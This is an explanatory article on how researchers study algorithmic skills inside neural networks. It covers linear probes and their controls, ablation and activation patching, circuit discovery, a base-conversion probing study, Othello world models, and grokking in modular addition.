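# How neural networks learn algorithmic skills: evidence from probes and mechanistic analysis

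## The tools and terms needed to study how a network learns a task

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable constants, called weights. Training sets the weights from examples, without anyone specifying a procedure. So when a network learns to add numbers, sort a list or find a route through a map, the people who trained it know what it does but usually not how. Mechanistic interpretability is the field that tries to work out how, by studying the weights and the activations, which are the numbers a network computes between input and output.

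Interest in how neural networks work internally is older than today's networks. In 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert worked out which functions certain simple architectures could and could not represent, and in 1991 Jeffrey Elman followed the internal states of a small network as it processed a sentence word by word. The long survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) traces the field's history back through both studies.

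*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) distinguishes two approaches. In reverse engineering, researchers break the network into parts, guess what each part does and test the guess. In concept-based work, they start with a quantity the network might plausibly compute and search for the part that represents it. Research on algorithmic skills uses both. People already know a correct procedure for the tasks it studies, an advantage that research on chatbots mostly lacks.

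### Tasks with a known solution

The intermediate quantities in multiplication are easy to list, whereas nobody can list those that a good summary of a news article requires. The school method for 47 × 36 begins with 7 × 6 = 42, writes down the 2 and carries the 4. A short program can compute this carry for each of the 8,100 pairs of two-digit numbers. Researchers then have an exact label for every input and can look for the carry in the network's activations.

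Eberle, McGee and colleagues (2025), in *Position: We Need An Algorithmic Understanding of Generative AI*, support their argument with the example of finding a route through a graph, which is a set of points and the links between them. Breadth-first search spreads outward from the start one step at a time. Depth-first search follows one branch to its end and then backs up. The two searches visit the points in different orders, so a network using one should hold different information at each stage from a network using the other. Eberle and colleagues also allow that a network may not search at all, because training has compressed the routines it needs most often into a direct mapping from question to answer.

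The network may use a procedure that researchers didn't think to list. Sharkey and colleagues give the example of a small transformer that solved modular addition, the arithmetic of a clock face, with a strategy resembling a Fourier transform, which researchers understood only in retrospect. A failed search for the carrying method taught in school therefore shows little more than that the method is absent in the form tested and at the place searched.

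### Inside a transformer

A transformer is a network that processes a sequence of tokens through layers of attention heads and MLPs. A token is a unit of text: a word, a piece of a word, a digit or a symbol. The network turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers, and keeps one such vector running at every position in the sequence. This running vector is the residual stream. Each component reads from it and adds its own output back. If h is the vector as it enters a layer, then, leaving out a rescaling step,

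h′ = h + Attention(h), and the layer's output is h′ + MLP(h′).

The final vector is the sum of the original token vector and every component's contribution. This makes the architecture convenient to study, because a researcher can remove one component's contribution and see what changes.

An attention head copies information from some token positions to others. At each position, it computes a "query" vector, compares it with a "key" vector from every position available to it, and converts the match scores into weights that add up to one. It then uses these weights to average a third set of vectors, the "values", and adds the result to the residual stream. An MLP (multi-layer perceptron) transforms the vector at each position separately. It multiplies the vector by a matrix, applies a simple non-linear function such as replacing negative numbers with zero, and multiplies the result by another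 matrix.

After the last layer, the network gives every possible next token a score, called a logit, and converts the scores into probabilities. One run through the network from input to output token is called a forward pass. A model can also write out a chain of thought, a series of intermediate steps, before its answer. Each token it writes then becomes input to the next pass.

An invented network that computes the carry when two digits are added shows how the parts work together. The input is two digits, a and b, followed by an equals sign, and the correct output is 1 if a + b is at least ten and 0 otherwise. Head P copies the first digit to the position of the equals sign by adding a·u to the residual stream there, where u is a fixed direction. Head Q copies the second digit by adding b·u. Head R attends to the equals sign itself and always adds the same constant vector. The residual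 stream now contains the sum as (a + b)·u, so the MLP only has to compute whether it is at least ten.

Training starts from random weights. The loss measures how wrong the network's outputs are, and is usually the negative logarithm of the probability the network gave to the correct token. It is 0.69 when that probability is one half and 0.01 when it is 99%. Gradient descent works out whether a small increase in each weight would raise or lower the loss, moves all the weights a small step in the direction that lowers it, and repeats this many thousands of times. Each step depends only on how small changes to the current weights affect the loss, so gradient descent does not reinforce an intermediate quantity that would be useful later unless it also lowers the loss now.

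### Probes

A probe is a simple model, usually linear, that a researcher trains to predict a chosen quantity from a network's internal activations. The method in its present form dates to Alain and Bengio's *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016). They attached a linear classifier to each layer of several image-recognition networks and compared the classifiers to thermometers, because a probe measures the network without changing it. According to Belinkov's *Probing Classifiers* (2021), language researchers had tried nearly the same method on word vectors a year earlier.

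To train a linear probe, researchers run the network on many inputs and record the activation vector h at one fixed layer and position, along with the value z of the chosen quantity for each input. They set some of the inputs aside and use the rest to find the weights w and the constant c for which w·h + c comes closest to z. If z is a category, they fit one score for each category and pick the highest. They then test the probe on the inputs they set aside, usually reporting accuracy for categories and R² for numbers. R² is one minus the ratio of the probe's squared error to the squared error of always guessing the mean, so 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than guessing the mean. They repeat the procedure at other layers and positions.

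In the invented network, the vector at the equals sign is the same for every input before the attention heads act, so a probe for a + b there has an R² of 0. After they act, the R² is 1.

Alain and Bengio found that on ResNet-50, an image classifier, the probes' error fell almost steadily with depth, from 99% at the input to 31% after the last block. A later layer cannot contain more information about the image than an earlier one, since it computes everything from the earlier one. The error fell because the network rearranged the information it already had into a form that a linear readout can use.

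### What a good probe score can hide

Even if a probe recovers a + b from the network's activations with a perfect R², that is almost no evidence that the network computes the sum. The same probe also recovers a + b perfectly from the raw inputs, with each digit coded as a row of ten zeros and ones, because a sum is a linear function of its terms.

The last digit of the sum is a better target. If either digit is fixed, the last digit of a + b takes each value from 0 to 9 once as the other varies, so neither digit alone helps predict it. A linear fit to the raw inputs can only add separate contributions from each digit, so its R² over all hundred pairs is exactly 0. If a probe on the activations reaches an R² of 1, some component has combined the two digits.

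It may have done so by accident, though, because random weights also combine their inputs. The same probe should therefore also be run on an untrained copy of the network. Alain and Bengio found that in a small network for recognising handwritten digits, the layers' random features cut the probe's test error from 8% to 2% before any training. The probe's error on the trained network would have to be below 2% to be evidence that training improved the features.

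Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, were concerned that a probe with enough capacity can learn a task on its own. Their real task was to predict a word's part of speech from its vector. For the control task, they randomly assigned each word in the vocabulary one of the 45 part-of-speech labels and used that label wherever the word occurred. These labels don't depend on grammar, so a probe has to recognise each word and memorise its label. Selectivity is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

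A linear probe on ELMo, a 2018 language model, scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control, a selectivity of 26.0 points. An MLP probe scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5, so it did nearly as well on the meaningless control task as on grammar. Shrinking its hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 raised selectivity to 16.6 with almost no loss of accuracy, while dropout, then the most popular way to restrain a probe, did not reliably help. The control also changed the comparison between ELMo's layers. The first layer's accuracy was 0.6 points higher than the second's, but its selectivity was 5.4 points lower.

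The reasoning behind random-label controls is disputed. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) uses the language model itself as the probe and reports a score of 74.48% on a random-label control, only 19.80 points below its score on the real task. By Hewitt and Liang's standard, that makes it a poor probe, although a separate test in the same paper pointed the other way. One proposed explanation is that a representation can carry information that helps with the control, so the high control score may not be due to the probe alone. This is part of a wider disagreement about how complex a probe should be. According to Belinkov, some researchers want the most powerful probe available because it gives the best estimate of the information present, while others want the simplest. A compromise is to score a probe on its accuracy and complexity together.

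The original control fits algorithmic tasks badly. Belinkov notes that it suits properties of single words and that it is unclear how to extend it to anything else. With ten digits, the control fails because ten random vectors in a space of a few hundred dimensions are almost certainly linearly independent, so a linear probe can give any digit any label. The probe scores 100% on the control, and selectivity is zero whatever the network has learned. Researchers therefore have to ask what structure a probe could exploit in each task and design the control around that. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), for example, probes predict whether inserting a given internal state into another run succeeds. States from early in the chain succeed more often, so a probe could score well by detecting only a state's position. One control gives all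 states at a position the same random label, and another shuffles the real labels among the states at a position. All 50 probes at the layers in question scored higher on the real labels than on the shuffled ones, by an average of 0.284 for the LLaMA 3.1 8B model, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

Because a probe is trained separately from the network, even one that passes every control shows only that a quantity is available at some layer, not whether the network uses it. Belinkov treats this as a main limitation of the method. Low scores are also ambiguous, since the quantity may be present in a form that the probe cannot decode.

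*How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (Palit, Draye and colleagues, 2026) shows that information can be available to a probe without the model using it to choose its output. The paper traced which internal features of the language model Gemma-2-2B fed a probe for toxic text and which fed the model's choice of next token. Removing the features that fed only the probe cut its average score from 102.5 to 41.3 and never changed the next token. Removing those that fed only the token changed it every time and left the probe's score at 101.8. The separation was less clean for truthfulness, where removing the probe's features changed the token in a quarter of cases. The features came from an approximation of the model's MLPs, so the exact figures warrant some caution. Networks trained to extract a digit in another base show the same difference between availability and use more plainly.

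### Changing the activations

Researchers find out what a network uses by interfering with it. In ablation, they remove or blank a component to see whether the network's behaviour changes. In the invented carry network, blanking head R does not change the answers, provided the MLP does not need the constant. Blanking head P by setting its output to zero has the same effect as making the first digit 0. The network then always outputs 0, which is correct for 55 of the 100 pairs.

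Zero is only one possible blank. Replacing P's output with its average over all inputs, 4.5·u, lets the network answer correctly on 75 pairs. The damage from ablating the same head depends heavily on the blank, so an ablation result means little unless the blank is reported. A drop in accuracy shows that the rest of the network relied on something at that place, but not what the component computes. The absence of a drop is weak evidence that a component is idle, because another may be doing the same job.

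Activation patching is a more targeted test that replaces an internal activation with the one from another input to see whether it determines the output. For example, the network answers 1 on "7 5 =" and 0 on "7 1 =". If we rerun "7 1 =" with head Q's output taken from the "7 5 =" run, the residual stream adds up to 12 and the answer flips to 1. So Q's output encodes the second digit, and later parts of the network use it. Patching can only detect the effects of activations that differ between the two runs. Both inputs here begin with 7, so patching P changes nothing, but this doesn't mean P is useless.

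The direction of patching also matters. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) distinguishes denoising, which copies activations from the clean run into the corrupted one to test which are sufficient to restore the behaviour, from noising, which copies them the other way to test which are necessary. Suppose the invented network had a spare head Q′ that also copied the second digit, and the MLP used the larger of the two copies. Noising Q, by putting the 1 into it in the run on "7 5 =", would change nothing because Q′ would still supply the 5. But denoising Q, by putting the 5 into it in the run on "7 1 =", would flip the answer. Q would therefore be sufficient but not necessary, and an experimenter who patched in only one direction would learn only one of these facts.

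Results also depend on the corrupted input and the metric, such as accuracy or the difference between the two logits. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) varied both in models of up to 6 billion parameters and found that these choices can lead to different interpretations. It recommends corrupting an input by swapping in comparable tokens. There is tentative evidence that some other corruptions push the model into states it would never normally enter, and failures in those states may reveal little about how it normally works.

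Researchers can also combine patching with probes. Once a probe has found a direction w, they can delete the activation's component along w, leaving h − (h·w / ‖w‖²)·w, and check whether the output gets worse. They can also copy only that component from one run to another. Barez and colleagues recommend using probes to generate hypotheses and these interventions to test them. They add that deletion may leave traces of the information behind or damage something else.

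A circuit is a subset of components and connections that carries out an identified computation. To find a circuit, researchers patch connections instead of whole components. ACDC, an automatic version of this search, starts at the output and works backwards. It patches each connection in turn, discards it if the output changes by less than a chosen threshold, and otherwise keeps it and moves on to the connections that feed into it. With "7 5 =" as the clean input and "2 1 =" as the corrupted one, ACDC would keep the connections from P and Q to the MLP and drop the one from R. With "7 1 =" as the corrupted input, it would also drop the connection from P, because the circuit always depends on the inputs used in the search.

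Testing every connection is slow, so a faster method, edge attribution patching, estimates all the effects at once. It multiplies the change in each connection's activation by the gradient, which is the rate at which the output responds to tiny changes. If the invented MLP gives the same answer for every sum well above ten, its gradient at 12 is zero, and the method would wrongly discard the heads that the task depends on. Later variants improve the estimate. Researchers still need to check the circuit by patching everything outside it with corrupted activations and seeing whether the behaviour survives. In real models it seldom survives fully, and according to Barez and colleagues, a circuit typically explains 60–80% of the variance in behaviour.

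### Following a skill through training

All of this describes a finished network. The researcher Naomi Saphra argues in a Quanta Magazine interview, *To Understand AI, Watch How It Evolves*, that studying only a finished network can be misleading, because training leaves behind structures that look important but no longer are. Her example is neurons in image classifiers that respond strongly to one class, such as cats. Performance improved when researchers prevented such neurons from forming during training, even though the neurons can look necessary in a finished network.

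The basic tool is the checkpoint, a saved copy of the network's weights from one moment of training. Researchers save many checkpoints and repeat the same analysis on each. They have to refit their probes every time, because the direction that represents a quantity may change between checkpoints, and an old probe would then fail even though the network still represents the quantity. The components that carry out an algorithm can also change while the algorithm stays the same.

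The choice of metric affects whether learning looks gradual or sudden. Suppose that an answer has eight digits and the network gets each one right with probability p, independently. The chance of a fully correct answer is p⁸, which is 0.4% at p = 0.5, 43% at p = 0.9 and 92% at p = 0.99. Steady improvement on single digits therefore looks like a sudden leap when the score counts only perfect answers. Some reported leaps are artefacts of this kind, but others are not, since Barez and colleagues also cite abrupt changes in continuous measures and in internal representations. An average loss can also fall smoothly even when the network makes many abrupt gains on separate skills at different times.

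A progress measure is a quantity that changes steadily during training and shows a skill forming before accuracy does. Researchers usually work out the finished mechanism first, then define a number that tracks how much of it is in place and compute that number on all the earlier checkpoints. The best-known examples are restricted and excluded loss, used for modular addition. This method relies on hindsight, and a measure that fits one completed run has not yet been tested as a predictor. Barez and colleagues point out that nearly all the evidence that internal changes come before changes in behaviour is retrospective.

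Researchers test why a network does or does not learn a skill with training-time interventions, which are changes to the loss, the data or the activations during training. These are needed because one thing can appear before another without causing it. For example, in masked language models, which learn by filling in hidden words, a pattern of attention that follows grammar appears shortly before a rapid gain on difficult grammatical tests. Suppressing the pattern during training delays the gain, which is much stronger evidence than the timing alone that the gain depends on the pattern.

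The cleanest experimental design starts two training runs from the same checkpoint and varies one factor. Such experiments have shown that degrading the data early in training can leave permanent deficits, while degrading it later does not. Each answer requires a full training run, or several if the result depends on the random starting weights, as it sometimes does. This is one reason the best evidence about learning comes from small networks.

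### Three meanings of "hard to learn"

When a network fails at a task, "it cannot learn this" may mean that no choice of weights for a network of that size computes the task in one forward pass. The textbook example is a single unit that outputs 1 when w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + c > 0 and has to detect whether exactly one of its two inputs is 1. It would need c ≤ 0, w₁ + c > 0, w₂ + c > 0 and w₁ + w₂ + c ≤ 0. Adding the two middle conditions gives w₁ + w₂ + c > −c ≥ 0, which contradicts the last. The unit therefore cannot learn the task however long it trains, but a network with one more layer can. Claims of this kind need a proof, and they hold only for the architecture in the proof. A transformer has a fixed number of layers, which limits how many sequential steps it can perform in one pass. A proof about one pass does not limit a model that writes a chain of thought, because it runs many passes, or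 one that calls a calculator, because it need not do the arithmetic itself.

The phrase may also mean that suitable weights exist but training does not reach them. A failed run cannot distinguish this from a true impossibility. A set of working weights can, whether built by hand or found by changing the loss or the data while keeping the architecture fixed. In the invented task, knowing only the second digit raises the best possible accuracy on the carry from 55% to 75%, so a head that copies just that digit already improves predictions. If the task is instead to predict the last digit of the sum, knowing one digit leaves the best possible accuracy at 10%, the same as knowing neither, so copying does not help until both digits are available. Small networks still learn modular addition, so the lack of a useful partial solution explains a delay but does not prove that training must fail.

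Training can also appear to succeed on every measure the researcher tracks, yet produce weights that work only on inputs like those in the training data. If the carry network is trained only on pairs whose first digit is 0 or 9 and whose second digit is never 0, the rule "answer 1 if the first digit is 9" is always right on those pairs, but it gets 5 + 6 wrong. Such a rule is called a shortcut because it fits the training data without carrying out the intended computation. Testing on unseen pairs of the same kind would not expose the shortcut, but testing on other first digits would. Blanking head Q would also expose it, because this should affect the output of a network that computes the carry but has no effect here. A similar problem can arise with length generalization, which is correct performance on inputs longer than any in training. A network can score 100% on inputs up to its training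 length and still fail on slightly longer ones.

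## Extracting a digit in another base: where probes and causal tests disagree

In base 16, the number 255 has the digits 15 and 15, because 255 = 15 × 16 + 15. Darade and Thorat (2026), in *Represented Is Not Computed*, trained transformers to find such digits. The network receives a number N, a base B and a digit position D, counted from zero at the right, and has to output

⌊N / B^D⌋ mod B,

where ⌊x⌋ means x rounded down and "mod B" means the remainder after division by B. For N = 255, B = 16 and D = 1, the power B^D is 16, the quotient N/B^D is 15.94, rounding down gives 15, and the remainder is 15. For D = 2 the power is 256, the quotient is just under 1, and the answer is 0.

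The formula suggests a step-by-step procedure, and each step produces an exact value that a probe could detect. Darade and Thorat's probes found all these values, in a plausible order. But their causal tests showed that the output did not depend on the intermediate values at the locations where the probes found them.

The prompt gives its three parts one character at a time, as in "N 255 B 16 D 1 O", and the network outputs a two-digit decimal answer after the O. N runs from 0 to 999 and B from 2 to 30. Darade and Thorat trained three ten-layer networks from different random weights and tested them only on number-base pairs left out of training, though each number and base had appeared in other training pairs. Two networks scored 100% and the third 99.50%, for an average of 99.83%. The networks couldn't have memorised the tested pairs, but the result doesn't show that they could handle numbers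 above 999.

### What the probes found

Darade and Thorat fitted linear probes for each quantity at every layer (0 to 9) and every named position. As a first check, they used linear regression to predict each quantity from the plain values of N, B and D.

| Quantity | Where the probe did best | R² there | R² from N, B and D alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| B^D | D's digit, layer 0 | 1.00 | 0.25 |
| N/B^D, rounded down or not | D's digit, layer 2 | 0.96 | 0.50 |
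| The answer | second output position, layer 9 | 0.94 | 0.33 |

This looks very much like a network working through the formula, computing the power first, then the quotient and finally the answer. But the raw-input regression is a weak comparison because it gets only three numbers, while the network gets a separate vector for each digit and can combine these vectors in many more ways.

With an R² of 0.96, the probe also recovers the quotient too coarsely for the formula's last step, which needs the exact whole number to find the remainder after dividing by 16. The typical error is √0.04, or a fifth, of the quotient's standard deviation. The quotient can be as large as 999, since it equals N when D is 0, so the errors run to tens. The network may represent the quotient more exactly in a form that a linear probe misses.

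### How much was decodable before training

Darade and Thorat then rebuilt each network with its original random weights and ran the same probes. The intermediate quantities were already substantially decodable, in some cases nearly as well as after training. To measure what training added, they calculated how much of the gap between the untrained network's R² and a perfect 1 it closed. Training closed 98% of the gap for B^D at D's digit in layer 0, and 89% for the answer at the second output position in layer 9. It added the least to the decodability of the quotient, which was the best evidence for a staged calculation. At D's digit, training never closed more than 33% of the quotient's gap on average (confidence interval 15% to 55%).

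Darade and Thorat point to the architecture, the way the prompt is split into tokens, and the structure of the data to explain why a probe can recover a quotient from a network with random weights. The size of the test set suggests a more specific reason, at least for B^D. The probes used examples from only ten bases, which allow fewer than sixty combinations of base and digit position, while each activation vector has 384 entries. If the random weights give each combination a fairly distinct vector, a linear probe has more than enough parameters to assign the right value to each one. Cross-validation would not reveal this, because the same combinations occur in both the fitting and testing examples.

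Training made even less difference to probe scores in *Interpreting GFlowNets for Drug Discovery* (2025), which probed a network trained to generate drug-like molecules. Probes on an untrained copy scored within 0.036 of those on the trained network for every molecular property, and for drug-likeness the scores were 0.581 and 0.586. Yet only the trained network could generate good molecules, so training had changed something the probes did not detect.

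On other tasks, the probe signal does come from training. *Inside the Loop* (2026) studied transformers that apply the same layers repeatedly to follow a chain of links, and probes on an untrained copy stayed within 0.008 of chance.

### What reaches the output

In the order N, B, D, O, only the output positions come after D's digit, so information at D's digit can affect the answer only if attention heads at the output positions copy it. This makes the hypothesis suggested by the probe results easy to test.

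Darade and Thorat first blocked those heads' access to D's digit, adding one layer at a time, and left all other attention alone. Blocking layer 0 changed nothing. Blocking layers 0 and 1 cut accuracy to 73%, adding layer 2 cut it to 56%, and blocking all ten layers cut it to 32%. Most numbers have only three or four possible digit positions, so a network might score roughly 32% by guessing the position.

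They also extended the block backward from layer 9. Accuracy was still 99.75% with layers 4 to 9 blocked and 91% with layers 2 to 9 blocked, but it fell to 35% when layer 1 was blocked too. So most of what the output needs from D's digit can pass at layer 1, where the heads copy the state left by layer 0. The quotient is most decodable at layer 2, but it is already highly decodable at layer 0. The timing therefore casts doubt on the staged procedure but doesn't establish what the heads copy.

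Patching can settle the question. Darade and Thorat ran the network on a second prompt, the donor, and gave the output positions the donor's key and value vectors for D's digit, keeping everything else from the original prompt. When they patched only layer 1 and used donors with a different D, the network gave the donor's answer in 68% of cases and kept its original answer in 25%. The share of donor answers ranged from 43% to 81% across the three networks.

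They then patched all the layers, using donors that differed from the original prompt in only one part. Suppose the original is N = 255, B = 16, D = 1, with the answer 15.

- A donor with N = 100 has a rounded quotient of 6. If the heads copied the quotient, the answer should change to 6.
- A donor with B = 10 has a rounded quotient of 25. The rest of the network would still be working in base 16, so the answer should change to 9, the remainder of 25 divided by 16.
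- A donor with D = 2 should change the answer to 0, whether the heads copy the quotient or just the digit position.

Only donors that differ in N or B therefore distinguish the two explanations. With both kinds, the networks kept their original answer 100% of the time. With donors that differed in D, they never kept it and gave the donor's answer in 99.84% of cases. A five-layer network trained the same way behaved almost identically.

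N, B and D might still combine somewhere else before the output. To check, Darade and Thorat searched backwards from the output for a small circuit, much as ACDC does, but blocked attention links instead of patching them. They kept a link if blocking it lowered accuracy by more than two percentage points. The resulting circuits contained 28% of the possible links between positions and still answered 93.4% of the test prompts correctly. Across the three networks, the circuits used 18 different links, 17 of which appeared in every network's circuit.

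In these circuits, the digits of N, the digits of B and the digit of D reach the output by mostly separate routes and combine only there. Repeating the search with other thresholds, for 27 runs in all, found no stable link that combined them earlier. However, the circuits leave about six points of accuracy unexplained, and a search that blocks one link at a time can miss routes that compensate for each other.

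These results support only the narrow claim that Darade and Thorat make, which is that the output positions get the digit position from D's digit, but not the decoded power or quotient. The network could still compute a quotient at the output positions, where all three inputs arrive. Nobody has yet worked out what happens there, so the study doesn't show that the network avoids the formula. Darade and Thorat suggest that the quotient decodable at D's digit may be a by-product. A transformer applies the same weights at every position, so an operation that is useful at the output also runs at D's digit, where nothing depends on the result. They did not test this idea.

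### Board positions in Othello-playing networks

Sometimes a probe finds something the network uses. The best-known example comes from Othello, a board game in which two players place black and white discs on an 8 × 8 grid. Each move flips the opponent's discs that lie in a line between the new disc and another of the player's own. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained an eight-layer transformer on 20 million random legal games. The training data contained only lists of moves, without the board or the rules, yet the network's top prediction was an illegal move only 0.01% of the time. When they left out all training games that began with a particular one of the four possible opening moves, the rate was still only 0.02%, so the network had not just memorised games.

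Li and colleagues probed for whether each square was black, white or empty. The best linear probe misclassified 20.4% of squares, not much better than 26.7% on an untrained network. Small MLP probes misclassified as few as 1.7% on the trained network and about 25% on the untrained one. Training accounted for most of what the MLP probes could decode, unlike with the quotient.

At each layer from a chosen starting layer to the last, they then adjusted the activations until the probe decoded a different state for one chosen square. If the network uses the board that the probe decodes, its predictions should match the legal moves on the altered board. The predictions did match, with an average of 0.12 errors per position (illegal moves predicted plus legal moves missed), compared with 2.68 without the edit. The edits also worked on boards that no legal game can reach, where they reduced the average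 from 2.59 errors to 0.06.

The poor linear scores came from how the question was put. In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) instead trained linear probes to classify each disc as "mine" (belonging to the player about to move) or "yours" (belonging to the opponent), and the probes reached 99.6% accuracy. A disc is black if it is "mine" on an odd-numbered turn or "yours" on an even-numbered one. This has the same form as the exactly-one-of-two problem that a single unit cannot solve, so a linear probe cannot recover the colour from ownership and turn. Their probe on a random network scored only about 35%, but always guessing each square's most common state would have scored 62%, so the random-network baseline isn't very informative.

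The stronger evidence again comes from an edit, this time a much simpler one. Nanda and colleagues added the probe's direction for "mine", "yours" or "empty" to the residual stream. Flipping a disc this way cut errors from 2.72 to 0.10, and erasing one cut them from 2.73 to 0.02.

This account of how the network plays is still incomplete. The edits worked only when they covered enough layers. From about the middle of the game, the network sometimes computed the correct legal moves in an earlier layer than the full board, which suggests that it has a second method for late positions, although edits still worked there. Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, studied the step from board to move and found that compact rules about the board described 913 of the 2,048 MLP neurons in layer 5 well. They then switched off the neurons for one pattern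 that makes a move legal. Away from the centre of the board, this cut the move's probability to under 1% of its original value in 7.7% of cases, compared with 0.8% when a different pattern made the move legal. The neurons clearly matter for the patterns they match, but other mechanisms must contribute too.

### What a probe result needs beside it

Results from untrained networks varied so much across these studies that each new task and architecture needs its own untrained baseline. *Learning to Read Out* (He, Shen and colleagues, 2026) compared probes on language models with probes on the untrained model, on the prompt's tokens alone and on random numbers. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) recommends further comparisons, such as with a network that has one block re-randomised or with a partly trained checkpoint, to help show where the decodable information comes from.

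Researchers also need to test a probe result with an intervention for which the proposed algorithm and rival algorithms predict different outputs, as they did for the donors that differed in N or B.

Where an intervention is made also matters, because a deletion that has no effect rules out only the place and route it tested. Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026), in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, trained small transformers to close nested brackets and decoded each bracket's nesting depth. Deleting the depth directions from the residual stream did not hurt performance on the harder tasks, while blocking attention to the matching opening bracket cut accuracy by 97 percentage points. The decoded structure could still matter elsewhere in the model. When they removed probe directions from the query and key vectors, which determine where a head attends, attention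 to the correct bracket fell by 0.78 to 0.89 on a scale from 0 to 1.

Low probe scores also call for caution. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (Huang and Chang, 2025) studied an image network that counts objects. In the middle layers, probes recovered the count poorly from the activations for image patches containing objects, yet replacing those activations could change the network's answer. In the final layers, probes on the same patches were over 90% accurate, but replacing the activations did not change the answer.

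To show that a network uses an algorithm with several steps, researchers would have to change each intermediate value in turn and check that the later values and the output change as the formula predicts. For example, if a network divides 255 by 16 and then takes a remainder, changing its quotient from 15 to 6 should make it answer 6.

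## Modular addition: an algorithm recovered from the weights and followed through training

Modular addition wraps around after a fixed number, as hours do on a clock. Modulo 7, for example, 3 + 5 = 1, because 8 divided by 7 leaves a remainder of 1. Small networks can learn the task perfectly, and researchers understand how they do it better than they understand how networks do almost any other task. Much of the interest began because networks can take surprisingly long to learn it.

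### Grokking

Power, Burda and colleagues (2022), in *Grokking*, trained small transformers on part of a table, such as the results of dividing x by y modulo 97, and tested them on the missing entries. Each number was an arbitrary symbol, so nothing in the input showed that 12 comes after 11. In their best-known run, the network trained on half the table and got nearly all of it right within 1,000 steps. Accuracy on the other half barely improved until about step 100,000 and approached 100% only near step one million. They called this grokking, a term now used for a rise in test accuracy that comes long after a network has fitted its training examples.

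The delay depends heavily on the amount of data. On a table of permutations of five objects, networks trained on 25–30% of the entries still generalized, but took 40–50% longer for each percentage point of data removed. With much more data, training and test accuracy rose almost together. The most effective aid was weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly towards zero at each step. It more than halved the data needed compared with most of the alternatives. On some tables, the networks failed to generalize. For x³ + xy² + y modulo 97, they only memorized the training entries, even with 95% of the table.

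Grokking can occur without transformers or algorithmic tasks. *Omnigrok* (Liu, Michaud and Tegmark, 2022) produced it on images, language and molecules, and also removed it from algorithmic tasks. The paper attributes grokking to the overall size of the weights. Training loss is low whenever the weights are large enough, but test loss is low only in a middle range, so a network whose weights are too large can fit its training data long before it generalizes. *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks* (Miller, O'Neill and Bui, 2023) found grokking in linear regression as well. These results help explain why generalization can be delayed, but they don't identify the procedure a network has learned once it generalizes.

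### Addition as rotation

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*, worked out that procedure for addition modulo 113. They trained a one-layer transformer with four attention heads and 512 MLP neurons on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. It soon got all the training pairs right, but its accuracy on the others stayed low until around epoch 10,000, when it rose to nearly 100%. (An epoch is one pass through the training data.)

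The trained network turns numbers into angles. Let p be the modulus, pick a whole number k, called the frequency, and let w = 2πk/p. The vector for the number a contains cos(wa) and sin(wa), the coordinates of a point on a circle. The attention heads and the MLP then combine the coordinates of a and b:

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)·cos(wb) − sin(wa)·sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa)·cos(wb) + cos(wa)·sin(wb)

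This adds the two angles. It also takes care of the remainder, because going past a full turn leads back to the same points. Finally, the network scores every candidate answer c:

cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b))·cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b))·sin(wc)

For each c, cos(wc) and sin(wc) are constants that the output weights can store, so this last step is linear. The score reaches its maximum of 1 when c equals a + b modulo p.

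With p = 7, a = 3, b = 5 and k = 1, each number is about 51.4° further round the circle than the one before. The number 3 has coordinates (−0.901, 0.434), and 5 has (−0.223, −0.975). The identities give a cosine of 0.201 + 0.423 = 0.624 and a sine of −0.097 + 0.878 = 0.782. Up to rounding, those are the coordinates of 1, which is the correct answer to 3 + 5 modulo 7. The table shows the scores for every candidate at each of the three frequencies available when p = 7.

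| Candidate c | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| k = 1 | 0.62 | 1.00 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.90 | −0.22 |
| k = 2 | −0.22 | 1.00 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | 0.62 | −0.90 |
| k = 3 | −0.90 | 1.00 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.22 | 0.62 |
| Sum | −0.50 | 3.00 | −0.50 | −0.50 | −0.50 | −0.50 | −0.50 |

With one frequency, the right answer leads by only 0.38. The right answer scores highest at every frequency, but the runners-up change from 0 and 2 for k = 1 to 4 and 5 for k = 2. Adding the scores from all three frequencies therefore increases the lead about ninefold, to 3.5.

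The benefit of using several frequencies is far greater modulo 113, where neighbouring numbers are only about 3° apart. A single frequency gives a lead of 1 − cos(2π/113), or 0.0015, which a tiny error could wipe out. The network that Nanda and colleagues analysed used five frequencies (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52), which together give a lead of 2.4 if weighted equally.

### The evidence for this algorithm

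Nanda and colleagues found the first clue in the weights. They took the table of number vectors and applied a Fourier transform, which rewrites a list of 113 numbers as a constant plus sine and cosine waves at 56 frequencies. Vectors with no periodic structure would contain all 56 frequencies, but only six had any real strength in this table, and later parts of the network made significant use of five of them. The weights leading from the MLP neurons to the output scores also consisted almost entirely of sines and cosines at these five frequencies. The remainder was less than 0.55% of the size of the whole.

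The activations also matched the algorithm. The output weights read ten directions in the MLP, one for the sine and one for the cosine at each frequency. Along each direction, cos(w(a + b)) or sin(w(a + b)) explained 93–98% of the variance in the activations. Products of sines and cosines at a single frequency described 433 of the 512 neurons well.

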